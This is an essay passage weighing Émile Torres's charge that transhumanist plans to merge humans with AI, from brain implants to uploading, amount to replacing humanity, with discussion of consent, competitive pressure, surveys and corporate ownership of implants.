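Torres places believers in an AI takeover on the same spectrum as philosophical pessimists, who think life contains too much suffering to be worth continuing, and radical environmentalists, who think humans are destroying nature. Borrowing a phrase from the scholar Adam Kirsch, Torres describes them all as "revolting against humanity". Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, a review of books by Kirsch and Adam Becker, calls the symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false. A pessimist wants nobody left to suffer, while a transhumanist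 usually wants far more minds, living far longer. This difference matters when judging motives, because a person who wants to live for ten thousand years doesn't hate life, but it would be little comfort to anyone who loved humans if they were all gone.

In *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, published in Truthdig, Torres concedes that many transhumanists never say the species should end, and calls their position "extinction neutralism". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, for example, has suggested that "legacy humans" could persist after posthumans arrive. Torres thinks this would make no practical difference, because posthumans would have better uses for the resources that humans consume.

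How likely that is depends on how much they would gain. Torres describes a future in which posthumans power their computers with almost all of the Sun's energy. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of that energy, so they would lose very little by leaving humans the planet. Competition would be much fiercer earlier on, when uploads and humans both needed power stations on Earth. Indifference would still be dangerous, since people have wiped out many animal species without wanting to, for very small gains.

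### What Altman proposed and what Torres adds

Altman didn't propose most of what *The Nation* article attributes to the merge. In his 2017 essay, he offers merging as the alternative to building digital intelligence and then fading away. He means that the whole species fades if there is no successful merge, whereas Torres, in the Truthdig article about Altman, applies the fading to people who decline to merge.

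Torres treats the prediction of slavery similarly. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that any future without a merge would bring conflict in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He was comparing a world with a merge to a world without one. Torres takes him to mean that people who refuse to merge will be slaves of the AI and of everyone who merged. *The Nation* article says that, by Altman's own account, ordinary people will be enslaved and then eliminated in his "best-case scenario". The best case in Altman's essay is the merge itself, and the essay doesn't mention killing those who stay out.

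Torres also adds the hive mind, which isn't in *The Merge*. Being able to share a memory doesn't oblige anyone to share it. But Torres's fear has some basis. In Bostrom's story about uploads that rent parts of their minds, economic competition breaks up individuals who might have preferred to stay whole.

Torres argues that Altman must mean uploading. In Torres's view, humans and AI can avoid conflict only by becoming one team, and since AI can't become biological, humans must become digital. But Altman described a team "where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and members of different species can care about each other, as shepherds and sheepdogs have for thousands of years. Friendship with a chatbot, one of the two examples Altman gives, doesn't require anyone to leave their body. His idea of a merge may be too vague to be useful, but that doesn't make it a secret plan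 to digitise everyone.

Torres has better evidence for what Altman personally finds attractive. Altman called uploading "the full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. In 2026 he told *The New Yorker* that winning would mean that people "crazy uplevel" and that an insane science-fiction future comes true for everyone. He gives no sign in these remarks that he would mind if *Homo sapiens* ended, as long as its members continued in another form. If "humanity" means the species, he is willing to see it end, and he ought to say so when he promises to benefit humanity.

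### Why would replacement be wrong?

Torres's writings also leave unclear what would be wrong with a replacement that everyone chose. In an academic article, Torres sides with equivalence views, which judge extinction only by the suffering and early deaths it involves. On these views, the end of the species "would not be bad at all" if everyone freely stopped having children. Yet in the Truthdig article about Yudkowsky, Torres asks readers to value the human species "as an end in itself". Someone who values the species that way should regret its disappearance however it happens.

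If the academic view is right, calling a merger "extinction" adds little to the argument against it. A merger would end the species harmlessly if everyone who merged survived, nobody suffered and nobody felt forced. Torres would need to show that a real merger would kill people, hurt them or leave them no choice.

Uploading might well kill people. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres uses the duplication problem to argue that an upload would be someone else, and quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a "very technologically sophisticated" form of suicide. Voluntary change isn't killing, but if uploading is fatal, it kills even those who believed it would only change them.

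This part of Torres's case is strong, but it relies on a disputed theory of personal identity and applies only to particular kinds of merger. It doesn't apply to devices that leave the brain alone. For those devices, Torres's case depends almost entirely on whether people would be free to refuse them.

### Could people refuse?

Transhumanists generally say that merging should be voluntary. The Transhumanist Declaration, which an international group first drafted in 1998, claims a moral right to enhancement for "those who so wish". In a 2001 essay, the transhumanist Anders Sandberg argued that the freedom to change one's body includes the freedom not to change it, because people could not trust the right if others could make it a duty.

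This is hard to reconcile with Phoenix's prediction, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), that people who refuse a brain chip will eventually give in, as they did with smartphones. Although he wasn't threatening anyone, the right to refuse isn't worth much if everyone who refuses today will eventually have to accept.

The pressure doesn't require anyone to behave badly. Suppose 100 equally able people apply for ten jobs, so each has a 10% chance. Then employers start to prefer applicants with an implant. The first person to get one is certain of a job. Once ten people have one, the other 90 have no chance, so they get implants too. All 100 have now had brain surgery, and each still has a 10% chance of a job. Each one consented, and each might honestly say it was sensible.

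Implants might also make people better at their jobs, in which case society would gain something from the surgery. But the applicants still couldn't return to their original situation, because anyone who had the implant removed would be the only one without it. Similarly, no law requires people to own a smartphone, but someone without one may struggle to use a bank, park a car or get into a concert.

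Governments could reduce the pressure. A 2008 law bars American employers from using genetic information in hiring, and a similar law could stop them from asking about implants. It would be harder to enforce if implanted workers were visibly faster, and harder still to agree on with rival countries. The pressure might also fade by itself. An implant won't save anyone's career for long if AI becomes so much faster than the brain, as in the earlier speed-up example, that employers do better without any human in the job.

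*The Nation* reports Kurzweil's warning that people who don't upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate", which Torres summarises as "Become posthuman or die out". The warning may be less menacing than it sounds, because Kurzweil expects enhancement to stop ageing and may just mean that people who refuse it will die at the usual age while everyone else lives on. This would still change who makes decisions. If those who refuse die at 85 and those who accept live for centuries, a society that is evenly divided at first will eventually contain hardly anyone who remembers why people refused.

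Children are the hardest case for anyone who relies on consent, because they can't choose whether to be born with human bodies. Some people in the tech industry seem to look forward to an end to biological reproduction. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host congratulated his guests on being the last generation who would need to think about reproducing biologically, since they could upload themselves instead. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Vox that he meets AI researchers who think it unethical to have a "bio baby". Both accounts are second-hand and the people in them are unnamed, so they can't show how common the attitude is.

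Most Americans don't share this enthusiasm. In November 2021, Pew asked more than 10,000 adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad, and 78% said they wouldn't want one themselves. But 77% favoured implants that would help paralysed people move.

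In a differently worded Pew survey in 2016, 66% said they wouldn't want a brain chip for better thinking, so opposition hadn't collapsed by 2021. But the 2021 survey took place more than two years before Arbaugh's operation, and seeing paralysed people use implants may have changed some minds since. The figures also can't refute Phoenix, because he predicts that people will refuse at first. Many people who once saw no need for a smartphone now own one.

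### Who could afford a merger, and who would own it?

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff opens his book *Survival of the Richest* (2022) with five wealthy men who paid him to come to a desert resort and then questioned him about surviving the collapse of civilisation. One asked how to control his guards once money was worthless. Rushkoff thinks uploading attracts such people, as bunkers and Mars do, because they want to get away from other people and from a world they have helped to damage. Torres takes up the idea in *The Nation* and concludes that the digital afterlife "is not for the 99.9 percent".

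This is plausible as a guess about some billionaires' motives, but uploading has a weakness as an escape plan. An upload needs a data centre, a constant supply of electricity and somebody to replace broken parts, while a person in a bunker needs only food and secure shelter. Until robots could do all the work of keeping uploads running, the rich would depend on the people they were trying to leave behind.

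Torres's claim that billionaires would never let the masses join them is also more confident than the evidence allows. Altman's science-fiction future was supposed to come true "for all of us", and his company makes money by selling to as many people as possible. In 2020 Musk said he hoped to bring the price of a Neuralink implant down to a few thousand dollars, including the surgery. Neuralink still has nothing on sale, so nobody knows what a healthy buyer would pay. The blog post *Living forever* observes that any new enhancement creates profound inequality in a trivial sense, because at first one person has it and the rest of mankind doesn't. How long that inequality lasts and what the early owners do in the meantime matter much more.

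The exclusion of the poor is also hard to reconcile with the idea that merging would itself be an extinction. If only 0.1% of people could upload, about eight million would become posthuman and about eight billion would remain as they were. Humanity would be in danger only if the eight million, or their machines, decided to get rid of everyone else. Torres predicts this, but the prediction is about how powerful people would act, and it would be just as frightening if they had kept their own brains and simply owned the AI.

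Who owns the technology could matter even to people who can afford to merge. Second Sight sold retinal implants that gave blind people a limited form of artificial vision, but it stopped supporting them after running into financial trouble. In 2022 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that more than 350 people around the world had obsolete devices in their eyes. If a device broke, its owner could lose the artificial vision for good. Someone whose memory partly depended on a company's servers would have far more to lose. An upload would be worse off still, since an unpaid bill could end its existence. Torres asks who will own the computers on which digital minds run, a question that none of the proposals for merging answers well.

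### Which mergers would replace humanity?

Whether Torres's charge is fair depends on which arrangement someone is proposing.

| Form of merger | Would it replace humanity? |
|---|---|
| Reliance on an assistant or chatbot | No, though people could lose skills and jobs |
| BCI that only reads | No |
| Bidirectional BCI | No, unless whoever controls it takes over its users' judgment |
| Implant that replaces a brain function | No, if the replacement is small |
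| Gradual replacement of the whole brain | Possibly, depending on what a person is and whether people keep their bodies |
| Scan-and-copy uploading, brain destroyed | Yes, if everyone does it and "humanity" means the species |
| Scan-and-copy uploading, brain left alive | No, unless the copies or their owners drive out the originals |

Torres would object to judging each form separately, since the harmless ones may lead to the others. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* calls Neuralink's goal of merging brains with AI "extinctionism", on the grounds that it moves the world towards a future run by posthumans. But Arbaugh's implant is much closer to the pacemakers that Torres accepts. Arbaugh uses it to play chess, and he would have the same reasons to want it if nobody had thought of uploading.

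Development could also stop at several points between his implant and a digital species. A company would have to write complex thoughts into the brain, replace living tissue with chips and persuade healthy people to have the surgery. Nobody has done the first two, and each would need new trials and regulatory approval. People who fear a digital species could oppose those steps and still accept implants for paralysed patients. They would need to watch children's hospitals as well as brain clinics, because a species can also end when parents stop having children like themselves.
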